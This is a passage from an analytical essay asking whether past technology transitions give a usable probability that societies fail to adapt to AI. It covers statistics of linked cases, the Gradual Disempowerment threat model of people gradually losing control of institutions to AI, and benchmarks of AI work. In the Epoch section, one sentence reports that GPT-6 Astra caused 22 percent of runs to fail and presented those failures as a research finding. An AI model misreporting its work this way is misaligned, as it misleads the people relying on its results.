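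Cluster-robust standard errors work well only when there are many clusters. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated data with between 5 and 30 clusters and tested a hypothesis they knew to be true. A sound test at the usual threshold should reject such a hypothesis 5 percent of the time. Tests that ignored the clustering rejected it 43 to 50 percent of the time. Cluster-robust tests did much better but still rejected it too often, because their standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters.

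No number of clusters guarantees that the method is safe. MacKinnon and colleagues report that 20 can be enough in very favourable cases and 200 can be too few in bad ones. A single oversized cluster is one of the main dangers. In one simulation where one cluster held half of the data, the rate at which tests rejected a true hypothesis rose towards 50 percent as the number of clusters increased to 201. If the fourteen modern cases belong together, the list of technologies also has one oversized cluster.

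The list is also hard to divide into clusters. The method assumes that clusters are independent, but small ones are still linked to each other. Dividing by century, for example, separates electricity from the computer, although electricity helped make the computer possible. Merging clusters until no links remain might leave two or three, which is far too few for the method to work.

Cameron and colleagues' own remedy was the *wild cluster bootstrap*. The researcher first fits a model in which the hypothesis under test is true and records how far each observation falls from the model's prediction. The researcher then tosses a coin for each cluster to decide whether to keep all of its deviations or reverse their signs, which produces an artificial data set. After producing many such data sets, the researcher calculates the share that give a result at least as extreme as the real one. That share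 is the *p-value*, and a value below 5 percent conventionally counts against the hypothesis.

In their simulations this brought the rejection rate close to 5 percent with as few as five clusters. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, showed that this apparent success was misleading. Five coin tosses have only 32 possible results, and reversing every sign gives a test statistic of the same size, so only 16 distinct values remain. A researcher who draws 999 artificial data sets therefore gets the same few repeatedly, including many copies of the real result. In Webb's example the real result appears 31 times, and the p-value could be anything from 14 to 20 percent.

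With five clusters, each distinct value of the bootstrap test statistic covers 6.25 percentage points, so the p-value of even the most extreme result can only be placed between 0 and 6.25 percent. That range is too wide to establish whether the p-value is below the 5 percent threshold, and with four clusters it doubles. Webb found that the older bootstrap methods perform poorly below eleven clusters and proposed choosing each cluster's weight from six values instead of two. This gives five clusters 7,776 possible patterns of weights, and the method performed well in simulations.

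The problem persists. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) derives a correction that removes most of the downward bias in cluster-robust standard errors and performs about as well as the best existing methods in most of its simulations. But the correction needs a reasonable number of clusters both with and without the policy or treatment under study. In simulations where only two or four clusters received the treatment, the corrected variance was sometimes negative, which is impossible for a real variance.

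Even a perfect solution to the few-clusters problem wouldn't help with the 24 transitions, because all these methods estimate uncertainty from differences between outcomes, and the outcomes here are identical. With no failures, the average failure rate and its cluster-robust standard error are both zero, and they would still be zero with a thousand clusters if none included a failure. Taken literally, a standard error of zero would mean complete certainty that societies never fail to adapt. Drawing whole clusters at random and recalculating gives the same result, because every new sample also contains only successes.

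### A weak record is not a warning

The record's weakness as evidence of safety does not suggest danger, even though an upper bound of 53 percent looks alarming next to one of 12 percent. An upper bound is the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out. It rises when there is less evidence, whatever the true rate is, and with no evidence at all it would be 100 percent.

If the 24 cases are independent, a perfect record is about 480 times as probable at a failure rate of 3 percent as at a rate of 25 percent. With four effective cases it is 2.8 times as probable, and with one it is 1.3 times. Having fewer effective cases makes the record weaker evidence for the lower rate, but it is still evidence for it, because a success is always more probable when the failure rate is lower. People would therefore have less reason to change the view they held before looking at history, whether they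 thought AI dangerous or safe.

There is an exception that depends on an extra assumption. Suppose someone gives a 95 percent probability to a world with independent cases and a 3 percent failure rate, and 5 percent to a world with completely dependent cases and a 25 percent failure rate. Four successes lower the probability of the more dangerous world to 4.3 percent, but 24 successes raise it to 7.6 percent. This is because 24 successes in a row are less likely when each case has its own small chance of failing than when a single outcome decides them all.

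Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall in confidence for safety software. To be conservative, they used the prior least favourable to the software among all those that fit an engineer's stated beliefs. If the engineer allows any chance that test results are positively correlated, that prior assigns the correlation to the cases in which the software is unreliable. Confidence then grows with the first successful tests but eventually falls towards zero.

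That pessimism makes sense for a reactor, where approving bad software is far worse than testing good software for longer. Applying it to history requires evidence that the worlds with strongly linked outcomes are also the dangerous ones. For software, Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests might have been too easy, or that the checking procedure might have missed failures. Similarly, the list of past technologies might include only those mild enough to last, or historians might have coded some failures as successes. Either could be true, but a low effective sample size is not evidence for either.

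## The case that the record gives no probability for AI

Optimists who count 24 independent cases and sceptics who count four both assume that the record applies to AI. Others think the earlier transitions are the wrong kind of case, which would make 3.8 percent and 17 percent equally unfounded as estimates of the chance that societies fail to adapt to AI.

The space shuttle shows how this can happen. By January 1986 it had flown 24 times and brought every crew home, so by Laplace's rule the chance that the next flight would fail was 1 in 26. The 25th launch was Challenger's, and the air at the launch site was about 2°C, some 8 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The cold stiffened the rubber seals in the booster rockets, hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off. Another hundred successful launches in warm weather would have lowered Laplace's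 estimate below 1 percent without revealing much about launches in the cold.

### A condition that every past case shared

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that throughout the historical record, economies, states and cultures could not run without people, and that AI may change this. They think this dependence is the main reason these systems have served people even moderately well. Part of the reason is also that people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy.

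Firms need workers and pay them, and the workers spend their wages on things they want, so firms make those things. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 percent for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. Beliefs and customs need people to pass them on, so a culture that ruins its own community tends to disappear with it.

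Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people limited how badly societies could treat them, because systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. They acknowledge that this need didn't guarantee decent treatment, since societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide.

Earlier technologies did not remove the need for people. The calculator took over arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. AI might take over those decisions too. On this account, people could lose control without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in capability. Firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't, and governments that live on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to please voters. Attempts to fix this could also backfire. If a state taxed AI profits to give everyone an income, its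 citizens would depend on it instead of funding it.

Kulveit and colleagues say the protection is hard to notice because "we have never seen its absence". That has a statistical consequence. Let *p* be the failure rate when institutions need people, and *q* the failure rate when they don't. If all 24 transitions took place while institutions needed people, the probability of a perfect record is

(1 − *p*)^24

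The formula doesn't contain *q*. Someone who thinks the two rates are unrelated therefore shouldn't change their view of *q* after studying the record, whether it contains 24 successes or 24,000. A regression on the list would have the same problem, because it can't estimate the effect of a variable that has the same value in every case.

Independent cases wouldn't help either. If archaeologists found a lost civilisation that had invented printing by itself and come through it well, the effective sample size would rise, but that civilisation would still have depended on its people.

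The argument's weak point is its assumption that *p* and *q* are unrelated. If societies coped with past technologies partly because change was slow, or because governments copied one another's solutions, those advantages might survive in a world that no longer needed human work. A low *p* would then be some reason to expect a lower *q*. The record gives no information about *q* only if the need for people accounts for nearly all of the past success, and Kulveit and colleagues do not show that it does.

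"Rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, are a partial exception to the rule that states have always needed their people. They rely less on taxpayers, though they still need officials and soldiers, and their governments tend to answer less to citizens. This supports the idea that governments answer to citizens because they need them. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can outlast some of the pressures that produced them.

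Being needed doesn't always lead to good treatment, either. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on human labour and obtained it by enslaving people. Need seems to protect people mainly when they can refuse to work, so the condition all the successes shared may be narrower than "institutions needed people".

### No reference class for extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion about numerical probabilities from the opposite side of the debate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) examines estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which some advocates cite when they call for restrictions on AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that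 none of these methods works for estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate the chance of an impact far larger than any on record. There is no such model for AI, and no suitable set of past cases. People have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

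Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, and past car accidents are a good enough guide for an insurer. Political events are harder to forecast from past cases. No country had ever left the euro when forecasters considered whether Greece would, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that they could compare a Greek exit with other withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction from AI much closer to the unique end of the scale.

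Forecasters must then rely on judgment, and they disagree. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, gave 0.38 percent. Track records can't show which group to trust, because errors about very rare events barely affect them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of telling which was better.

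If the record gives no probability for AI, it supports neither high nor low estimates of the risk. An optimist who rejects a 10 percent chance of extinction because nothing comparable has happened can't use the same history to put the chance at one in a thousand.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on people who want restrictions, because they believe a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a principle about legitimate government, so someone could accept everything they say about probability and still prefer to put the burden on the companies building AI. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader objected in the comments that the same uncertainty should keep them from being confident of that.

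Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also in tension with their own use of history. In their essay on probabilities, they accept "qualitative insights" from past breakthroughs but reject quantitative estimates. They mostly keep to that rule in their later work on AI as a normal technology, but they also call its thesis a historically grounded default and a description of the median outcome. Those are claims about what is likely, even without a number. The two positions are consistent only if history is a fair guide to how fast AI spreads and a poor one to whether people could lose control of it.

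Extinction is one kind of failed adaptation, but a society also fails if its people survive and lose control of its institutions, so failure is at least as probable as extinction. If historians code outcomes society by society, failed adaptation has precedents, such as the societies colonised with the help of the three-masted ship. Human extinction has no precedent and couldn't have one, because nobody would be left to record it. The case against a reference class is therefore much stronger for extinction than for failed adaptation. To extend it to failed adaptation, a critic needs a further reason to set the past aside, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues give.

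### When a difference justifies setting the record aside

Every general-purpose technology was new in some respect. Writing let people store words outside memory, and the steam engine let them turn heat into motion on an industrial scale. If novelty alone justified dismissing earlier experience, people could have dismissed it before every transition on the list. That is why defenders of the record complain that "AI is different" can't be tested.

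The assumption in dispute is *exchangeability*. Cases are exchangeable if, before the outcomes are known, there is no reason to treat any of them differently, so that swapping their labels would leave every probability unchanged. Exchangeable cases can still be dependent. Before examining identical twins, an optician has no reason to expect one rather than the other to be short-sighted, so the twins are exchangeable. But they aren't independent, because finding that one is short-sighted makes it more likely that the other is.

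Laplace's rule requires AI to be exchangeable with the 24 earlier technologies. Suppose someone knows what all 25 technologies do but not how any of the transitions went, and then learns that exactly one of the 25 failed. If the cases are exchangeable, each technology has a 4 percent chance of being the failure. Anyone who would give AI a higher chance than that doesn't really accept the rule's estimate of 3.8 percent.

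Many people would also assign a higher probability to biotechnology or the three-masted ship than to the wheel. The 24 cases probably aren't exchangeable, so the estimate is doubtful even without AI on the list.

The usual remedy is to sort cases into groups and assume exchangeability only within each group, as a doctor does when judging a smoker's risk from other smokers of the same age. But a forecaster who sorts finely enough will put every case in its own group and have no record left to use, so some limit is needed on which differences count. A reasonable limit is to count a difference only if someone can describe the mechanism by which it affects the outcome, and names it before the outcome is known. Otherwise a critic can always find something unusual about a case after it goes wrong.

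Challenger's cold launch meets both requirements. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold would stiffen the seals. They also had evidence, because after the coldest earlier launch they had found signs that hot gas had got past some of the seals. The crew's names also differed from flight to flight, but that difference doesn't meet the requirements because nobody could have explained why it mattered.

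The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also meets both. Kulveit and colleagues spelled out its steps when they published it in January 2025, and they credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with describing "worker-replacing" technology in 2018. The argument has less supporting evidence than the damaged seals provided. The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which have lost only part of their need for people.

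Meeting these requirements doesn't make an argument correct. A farmer in 1790 who predicted mass idleness from farm machinery would have named a real mechanism in advance and still been wrong, because new jobs appeared that the machines couldn't do. The forecast for AI therefore depends heavily on whether AI can do the new jobs too. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Remote Labor Index* with the example of human calculators, who could retrain for other work when the electronic calculator replaced them. An AI with general cognitive skills might be able to do that other work too.

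### Whether the shared condition is changing

The Remote Labor Index measures how much freelance computer work AI can do from start to finish. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, mostly from experienced freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's original brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

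In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks this result alone establishes that the model can do work that AI could not do before.

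Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July test, a second AI agent inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a spending limit of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models tested with it. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved. These differences matter less to whether employers still need people, because an employer cares what the whole system can deliver, and $150 is less than the median freelancer charged.

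A score of 41.3 percent means that AI still failed on most projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or doing anything physical. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports less impressive results from routine work at one organisation, the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, but a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met the standard.

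Hong and colleagues point out that an AI's partial success at a task may have little economic effect until it crosses a threshold, because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. They had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. If they are right, the need for people could stay high while scores rise, and then that need could fall quickly, one task after another.

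But even a score of 100 percent would show only that AI could do a large class of existing jobs, not that institutions had stopped needing people. Employers might still want people for other work, and citizens might keep control through elections even if their labour had lost most of its value.

Income is a more direct sign of whether the economy needs people's work. American employees' pay and benefits have been falling since about 1970 as a share of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. In recent years they have made up slightly more than half of it.

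The 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues cite is higher because it also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. If their argument is right, we would expect labor's share to fall, but this decline began decades before AI could do much paid work, so AI can't explain most of it. Even a sharp new fall could have another cause, such as weaker competition between firms or an investment boom. Profits also grew faster than wages during Engels' pause, and Britain's transition counts as a success in the record.

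A share of income also measures what people are paid, which can differ from how much anyone needs them. Workers with little bargaining power can be poorly paid even if they are impossible to replace. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and the security forces.

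## How far past technology transitions depended on one another

All 24 transitions turned out the same way, so their outcomes can't show how closely the cases are linked. That evidence has to come from the history of the technologies. Many of the 24 grew out of earlier ones, many spread during the same decades, and the whole list is drawn from one group of societies.

### Technologies that grew out of others

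The clearest example is the steam engine, which powered both early railway locomotives and iron steamships. Similarly, the computer depended on electricity, and the Internet depended on the computer.

Bekar and colleagues also trace less obvious links. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove the machines, and those that used the most power had to stand close to it. Electric motors let owners give each machine its own drive and arrange the machines in the order of the work. This change, together with tools that could cut hardened steel, helped make possible Ford's assembly line, which produced the family car in large numbers. Electricity, mass production and the motor vehicle are separate entries on the list, but mass production and the motor vehicle owe a good deal to electricity. Electricity itself owes something to the three-masted ship. As Columbus's navigators crossed the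 Atlantic, they found that the angle between their compass needles and true north kept changing. This became a serious problem for navigation, and in 1600 William Gilbert made the study of magnetism, which is closely related to electricity, into a science.

To see how much depends on electricity, Bekar and colleagues imagine removing it and letting people use the next best alternatives. Semaphore and fast mail could partly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the high-speed computer, the Internet, or most products of biotechnology and nanotechnology, so four of the last five entries on the list would be lost.

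One invention can lead to another without the outcomes of the two transitions being correlated. Suppose a society could reach each of ten transitions only by coming through the one before, and all ten were equally hard to come through. Ten successes would still be ten pieces of evidence about how often transitions fail, provided someone would have recorded a failure. The dependence of later inventions on earlier ones weakens this evidence only if coming through one transition made it easier to come through the next.

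Experience with steam-powered mills probably helped societies manage the railway. A mill town already had mechanics, coal merchants and people used to factory hours when the railway arrived. But *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (Nuvolari 2019) describes how engineers in mining, manufacturing and shipping developed high-pressure steam engines largely separately, and how improvements from one trade often failed in another. Railways also created problems that mill engines did not, such as preventing collisions and acquiring land across a whole county, so a society could have managed steam in the mill well and the railway badly. This suggests that how well a society manages one technology is positively correlated with how well it manages the next one descended from it, but that the correlation is well below 1.

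### Transitions that overlapped

General-purpose technologies spread slowly, so several transitions were usually under way at once after 1750. Nuvolari's figures for Britain show how slowly steam spread. Steam engines made up less than 3 percent of the value of the country's plant, machinery and equipment in 1800, about 8 percent in 1830, 11 percent in 1870 and nearly 13 percent in 1907. The steam power installed in British industry grew more than sixfold between 1870 and 1907. By 1907 Britain also had railways, iron steamships, electric power, internal combustion engines and motor cars.

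These overlapping transitions share a single outcome. Britain kept functioning through both steam and electricity, but historians can't observe its adaptation to one separately from its adaptation to the other. Counting that shared outcome as half a dozen successes overstates how much evidence there is.

The First World War shows how failures could happen together. The Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires all fell during the war or in its aftermath. Most historians blame politics more than technology, but one who blamed industrial technology would have good reason to count these collapses as failures to adapt to several technologies at once. Railways carried the armies, factories made the shells, and engines drove the ships, lorries and aircraft. Successes are just as hard to divide between technologies, so it is also hard to say which ones Britain adapted to.

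Overlap is a much smaller problem before 1750, when a new entry appears about once every thousand years. The exceptions are at the beginning, when the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals and the smelting of ore overlapped.

### Societies that shared institutions

The cases in *Economic Transformations* are so alike partly because of the book's subject. Lipsey and colleagues wanted to explain how technology transformed the West and made it, until recently, the world's only dominant technological force, so their list follows one line of societies, from the early farmers of the Near East to modern Europe and North America. A history of how technology transformed China would have some of the same entries and some different ones, and the shared entries might have different outcomes.

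Institutions built for one technology often helped with the next. Bekar and colleagues describe how the Atlantic trade required large, very risky investments, which led merchants and investors to invent or greatly improve marine insurance and the joint-stock company. Joint-stock companies later built Britain's railways. If the joint-stock company helped Britain cope with both the ship and the railway, the two successes have a common cause, and a defect in it could have spoiled both.

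Shared institutions produced different results at different times. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay for the IMF's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) describes the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom worked 18-hour days for collapsing wages after machines took over weaving. British wages stagnated for a long period, known as Engels' pause, then rose with productivity in the second half of the 19th century. In many leading economies, wages have been flat since the late 20th century even though productivity has risen. Workers in much the same countries thus fared differently under steam, electricity and computing. This is evidence against a correlation close to 1 between transitions, at least for wages. It is weaker evidence about complete breakdown, because a shared institution might prevent breakdown every time while wages rise or fall for other reasons.

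### How many groups there are

Historians of technology have long doubted that the list contains so many separate events. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept of a general purpose technology "may be getting out of hand". They thought history might be too short to hold that many distinct revolutions, and that some entries might be parts of a deeper breakthrough.

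Several published schemes combine the entries into larger groups. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone match general-purpose technologies to five technological transformations described by the physicist and economist Robert Ayres. These are steam power (1770–1800), factories and railways (1825–50), electricity and the internal combustion engine (1860–1900), mass production (1930–50), and the computer and the Internet (from 1980). This covers eight of the fourteen technologies since 1750. Of the other six, the iron steamship, motor vehicle and airplane could be grouped with the engines that powered them, but lean production, biotechnology and nanotechnology don't clearly belong to any of the five transformations. Ayres also equated the first two transformations with the first industrial revolution, so his scheme could also be read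 as having four.

Kishtainy uses the more familiar division into three industrial revolutions, built around steam, electricity, and information and communication technology. Nuvolari also prefers three, because some clusters of technology took more than a century to run their course, too long to fit waves of growth lasting about fifty years. He thinks the technologies in a cluster developed together as a "development block", in which progress in one prompted progress in the others. In Britain's first industrial revolution, the block consisted of machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and iron. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and coal fuelled the making of iron for more engines.

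The shortest list of past transitions has two entries, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call these *production revolutions* and consider them more extreme than any other technological change. They find no clear evidence that a single technology has caused change on that scale by itself.

The table counts each group as one independent success, even if the transition is still under way. It gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, first for the groups alone and then with the ten pre-1750 technologies added as separate cases.

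| Grouping | Cases | Upper bound | Upper bound with the ten older technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies since 1750, counted separately | 14 | 19% | 12% |
| Ayres's transformations | 5 | 45% | 18% |
| Industrial revolutions | 3 | 63% | 21% |
| Production revolutions | 2 | 78% | (already includes farming) |

The number of independent cases depends more on whether the ten older technologies count than on whether there are three modern cases or five. A sceptic who counts only three modern cases but accepts the ten older technologies as independent successes still has thirteen cases.

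The best grouping depends on the forecast. The full list is reasonable for questions about whether governments can write rules for a particular technology, because railways and aircraft needed different rules and a government could get one right and the other wrong. Ayres's transformations lasted 20 to 40 years, about the length of a career, so they suit questions about jobs and investment. The three industrial revolutions are better for questions about how a whole economy reorganises around a new source of power or a new way to handle information.

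The two production revolutions are the right comparison for people who expect AI to change the basis of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reserve the term "radically transformative AI" for change on that level. The more forecasters expect from AI, the fewer precedents they have. Those who think AI will matter about as much as electricity have a fairly long list to draw on, but those who expect another industrial revolution have two cases, one of which took thousands of years.

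### Farming and writing began more than once

The oldest transitions provide the strongest evidence that past transitions did not all depend on one another. People began farming independently in the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, Mesoamerica, the Andes and eastern North America. They invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and possibly in Egypt. These are independent replications, since the first maize growers in Mexico, for example, learned nothing from wheat growers in Syria.

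Counting six separate origins of farming and three of writing turns two entries on the list into nine cases. If all nine were successes, they alone would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 28 percent, compared with 63 percent for the three industrial revolutions. Early cases such as ancient Mexico are therefore more useful as independent evidence than recent ones such as lean production.

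The societies that developed farming independently are also the least like ours. Farming spread over so many generations that few people can have noticed a transition. Archaeologists can often tell that a village lasted, but they have much more trouble telling who controlled it or whether its people had any say. Farmers also displaced foragers in many places, and a study that coded outcomes society by society would count the foragers' societies as failures. Outcomes are therefore hardest to establish for the independent cases, and the modern cases, though well documented, are the most closely linked.

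Printing falls somewhere between the two. Chinese printers used movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, and historians disagree about whether the idea reached Europe. For a forecaster, the answer matters less than whether the outcomes were independent. Even if Gutenberg had copied a Chinese press, China's experience with printing would have been largely separate from Germany's.

### Counting countries instead of technologies

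Each country's adoption of a technology could count as a separate case if countries can experience the same technology separately. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries. Complete data would give 2,490 combinations of country and technology, about a hundred times as many cases as the list of 24.

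The main advantage of coding outcomes country by country is that they would vary. India got its first passenger railway in 1853, under British rule. Japan opened its first line in 1872 with British engineers and money borrowed in London, but kept its own government. With some failures among the cases, a statistician could estimate how strongly the cases are linked. Comin and Hobijn's data wouldn't be enough, because they cover when and how widely countries adopted each technology, not whether society kept functioning or who controlled it. Someone would have to judge those outcomes and then separate the effect of the railway from that of the empire that built it.

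Cases in different countries are also linked because technology spreads between them. India and Japan both got railway engineers, equipment and much of the finance from Britain. Anthropologists use the term Galton's problem for the difficulty of drawing conclusions from societies that resemble each other through common descent or borrowing. If outcomes for the same technology had a correlation of 0.5 between countries, the 2,490 combinations of technology and country would provide about as much evidence as 30 independent cases. Even that figure assumes that the 15 technologies are independent of one another.

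Adopting a technology late is also easier, because a country can see what went wrong elsewhere and copy the solutions. Many countries had time to do this. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, although the lag has been shorter for newer technologies. A new AI model can reach most of the world within days, so few countries will have a chance to learn from others first. The most relevant cases are therefore the societies that adopted each technology first, and counting later adopters doesn't add to them.

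### The Industrial Revolution as a single draw

Crafts (1975) argued that historians can't conclude that something about Britain was superior from the fact that it industrialised first, as they often have. He made the argument in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper that became an article in 1977. Many historians thought the decisive events were two inventions in cotton spinning, Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Arkwright's water frame. The natural way to explain the date of these inventions would be a regression on possible causes such as demand, wages or scientific knowledge, but there is only one observation. Crafts concluded that adding the countries that industrialised in the 19th century wouldn't solve the problem, because they were imitating Britain, their supposed causes would be hard to separate, and there would still be too few cases for so many causes.

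Crafts thought of invention as a search in which economic conditions affect the odds but don't determine the result. He compared England's lead to an FA Cup upset in which Walsall beat Arsenal 2–0. One such match doesn't show that Walsall would win most of a long series. France could plausibly have led instead. In the figures he cites, French industrial output more than quadrupled between 1700 and 1780 while Britain's roughly doubled, and income per head grew by 27 percent in France and 29 percent in Britain. French inventors came very close to anticipating Hargreaves at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s.

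The economist Walt Rostow objected in a comment, *No Random Walk* (1978). He had explained Britain's surge in *The Beginnings of Modern Growth in Europe* (1973) as the result of several converging forces, including rivalry between states and the growth of world trade. He also thought Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of entrepreneurs who put inventions to use. Crafts replied in a note, *Entrepreneurship and a Probabilistic View of the British Industrial Revolution* (1978).

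Rostow makes a good point about scale. If far more people were searching in Britain, its lead came from many attempts, over which luck tends to even out. But a larger search only improves the odds, which is compatible with Crafts's view. Crafts never claimed that the Industrial Revolution was pure luck, and he thought it might have been almost certain to begin somewhere in Europe by 1800. He also cites evidence that France granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, which makes it doubtful that Britain was searching harder all along.

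Crafts and Rostow were arguing about which country would industrialise first. Crafts's reasoning is harder to rebut when applied to whether a society would come through industrialisation, because there were thousands of inventors but only one first industrial society. Britain came through, but a 95 percent chance of coming through would make that outcome less than twice as likely as a 50 percent chance would, so it is weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth.

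The outcome of an early transition may also have influenced the outcomes of later ones. Crafts suggested that an economy that was lucky at the start could have much better chances later, because one decisive invention makes others more likely. *Understanding growth in Europe 1700–1870* (2009) describes a similar model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti. In the model, poor households avoid investing in productive new technology because they can't spread the risk. A few lucky outcomes make them rich enough to do so, they invest more, and growth then sustains itself. Two identical economies can therefore end up on very different paths. If Britain's success with steam produced the wealth and stability that later helped it cope with electricity and the car, the later successes are not fully independent of the first.

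### Arguments that use even fewer cases

Current comparisons between AI and earlier technologies often rest on far fewer than 24 cases. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), Esposito and Zhang compare four technologies by the number of years since each one's first usable product. They start electricity at the Niagara transmission line of 1896, the personal computer at the first mass-market machines of 1977, the internet at its commercial opening in 1995, and AI at the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years after the personal computer's start, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work. Generative AI had reached 45 percent at the same age. The internet had reached 42 percent after six years, so Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread quickly but not without precedent.

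Excluding AI, the case to be explained, leaves three precedents, two of them from computing. The internet could spread so fast partly because 46 percent of workers already used computers at work in 1993, two years before the date from which its spread is measured. Generative AI then reached people who already had both a computer and an internet connection. The speed of each technology depended on the ones before it, so the internet is a useful guide to how fast AI can spread, but not an independent one.

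Esposito and Zhang also report that the time from first usable product to mass standard has stayed at about four years, but they have even less evidence for this regularity. They date a mass standard for only two of the technologies, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022, so their evidence comes from one past case and AI itself.

Esposito and Zhang's evidence about jobs is much more detailed. By 1998, firms that had first hired employees in 1978 or later accounted for 42 percent of American payroll jobs. They compare 84 industries and find that, in those more exposed to automation, established firms fell behind first and newer firms seemed to catch up later, although the estimate for the newer firms is too imprecise to be sure. The data cover tens of millions of jobs but only one transition in one country. Data on more industries would give a better account of what happened when computers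 arrived, but wouldn't show whether the next technology will follow the same order.

Other writers rely mainly on electrification. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) cites the analysts Azeem Azhar and John Burn-Murdoch as examples. He calls electrification a good choice because its slow payoff helped economists understand why computers took so long to raise productivity. But he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War and to the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly soon.

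The postwar boom adds more useful evidence than the information technology boom because, as Krugman points out, radical new technologies didn't drive it. If an economy can do that well without a radical new technology, a good outcome after electrification may owe less to how society handled electricity than it seems. The information technology boom adds less independent evidence, since computers run on electricity and economists were already using electrification to explain why the benefits of computers were delayed.

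## What happens when other fields treat linked cases as independent

Anthropologists, economists and psychologists also work with linked cases. Unlike the 24 transitions, their cases have varied outcomes, so these researchers can measure how much error comes from treating linked cases as independent.

### Galton's objection

The anthropologist Edward Tylor's *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would predict. More than thirty peoples named a father after his child. The Bechuana of southern Africa, for example, called the missionary Moffat "Ra-Mary", father of Mary. Twenty-two of these peoples also expected a husband to live with his wife's family, where chance would have given 11. Tylor took such overlaps as signs of causes that act on all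 of humanity.

The statistician Francis Galton asked how independent the peoples were. If several had inherited or borrowed a pair of customs from the same source, Tylor was counting copies of one original as separate cases. The institute's journal printed Galton's objection after the paper as *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*.

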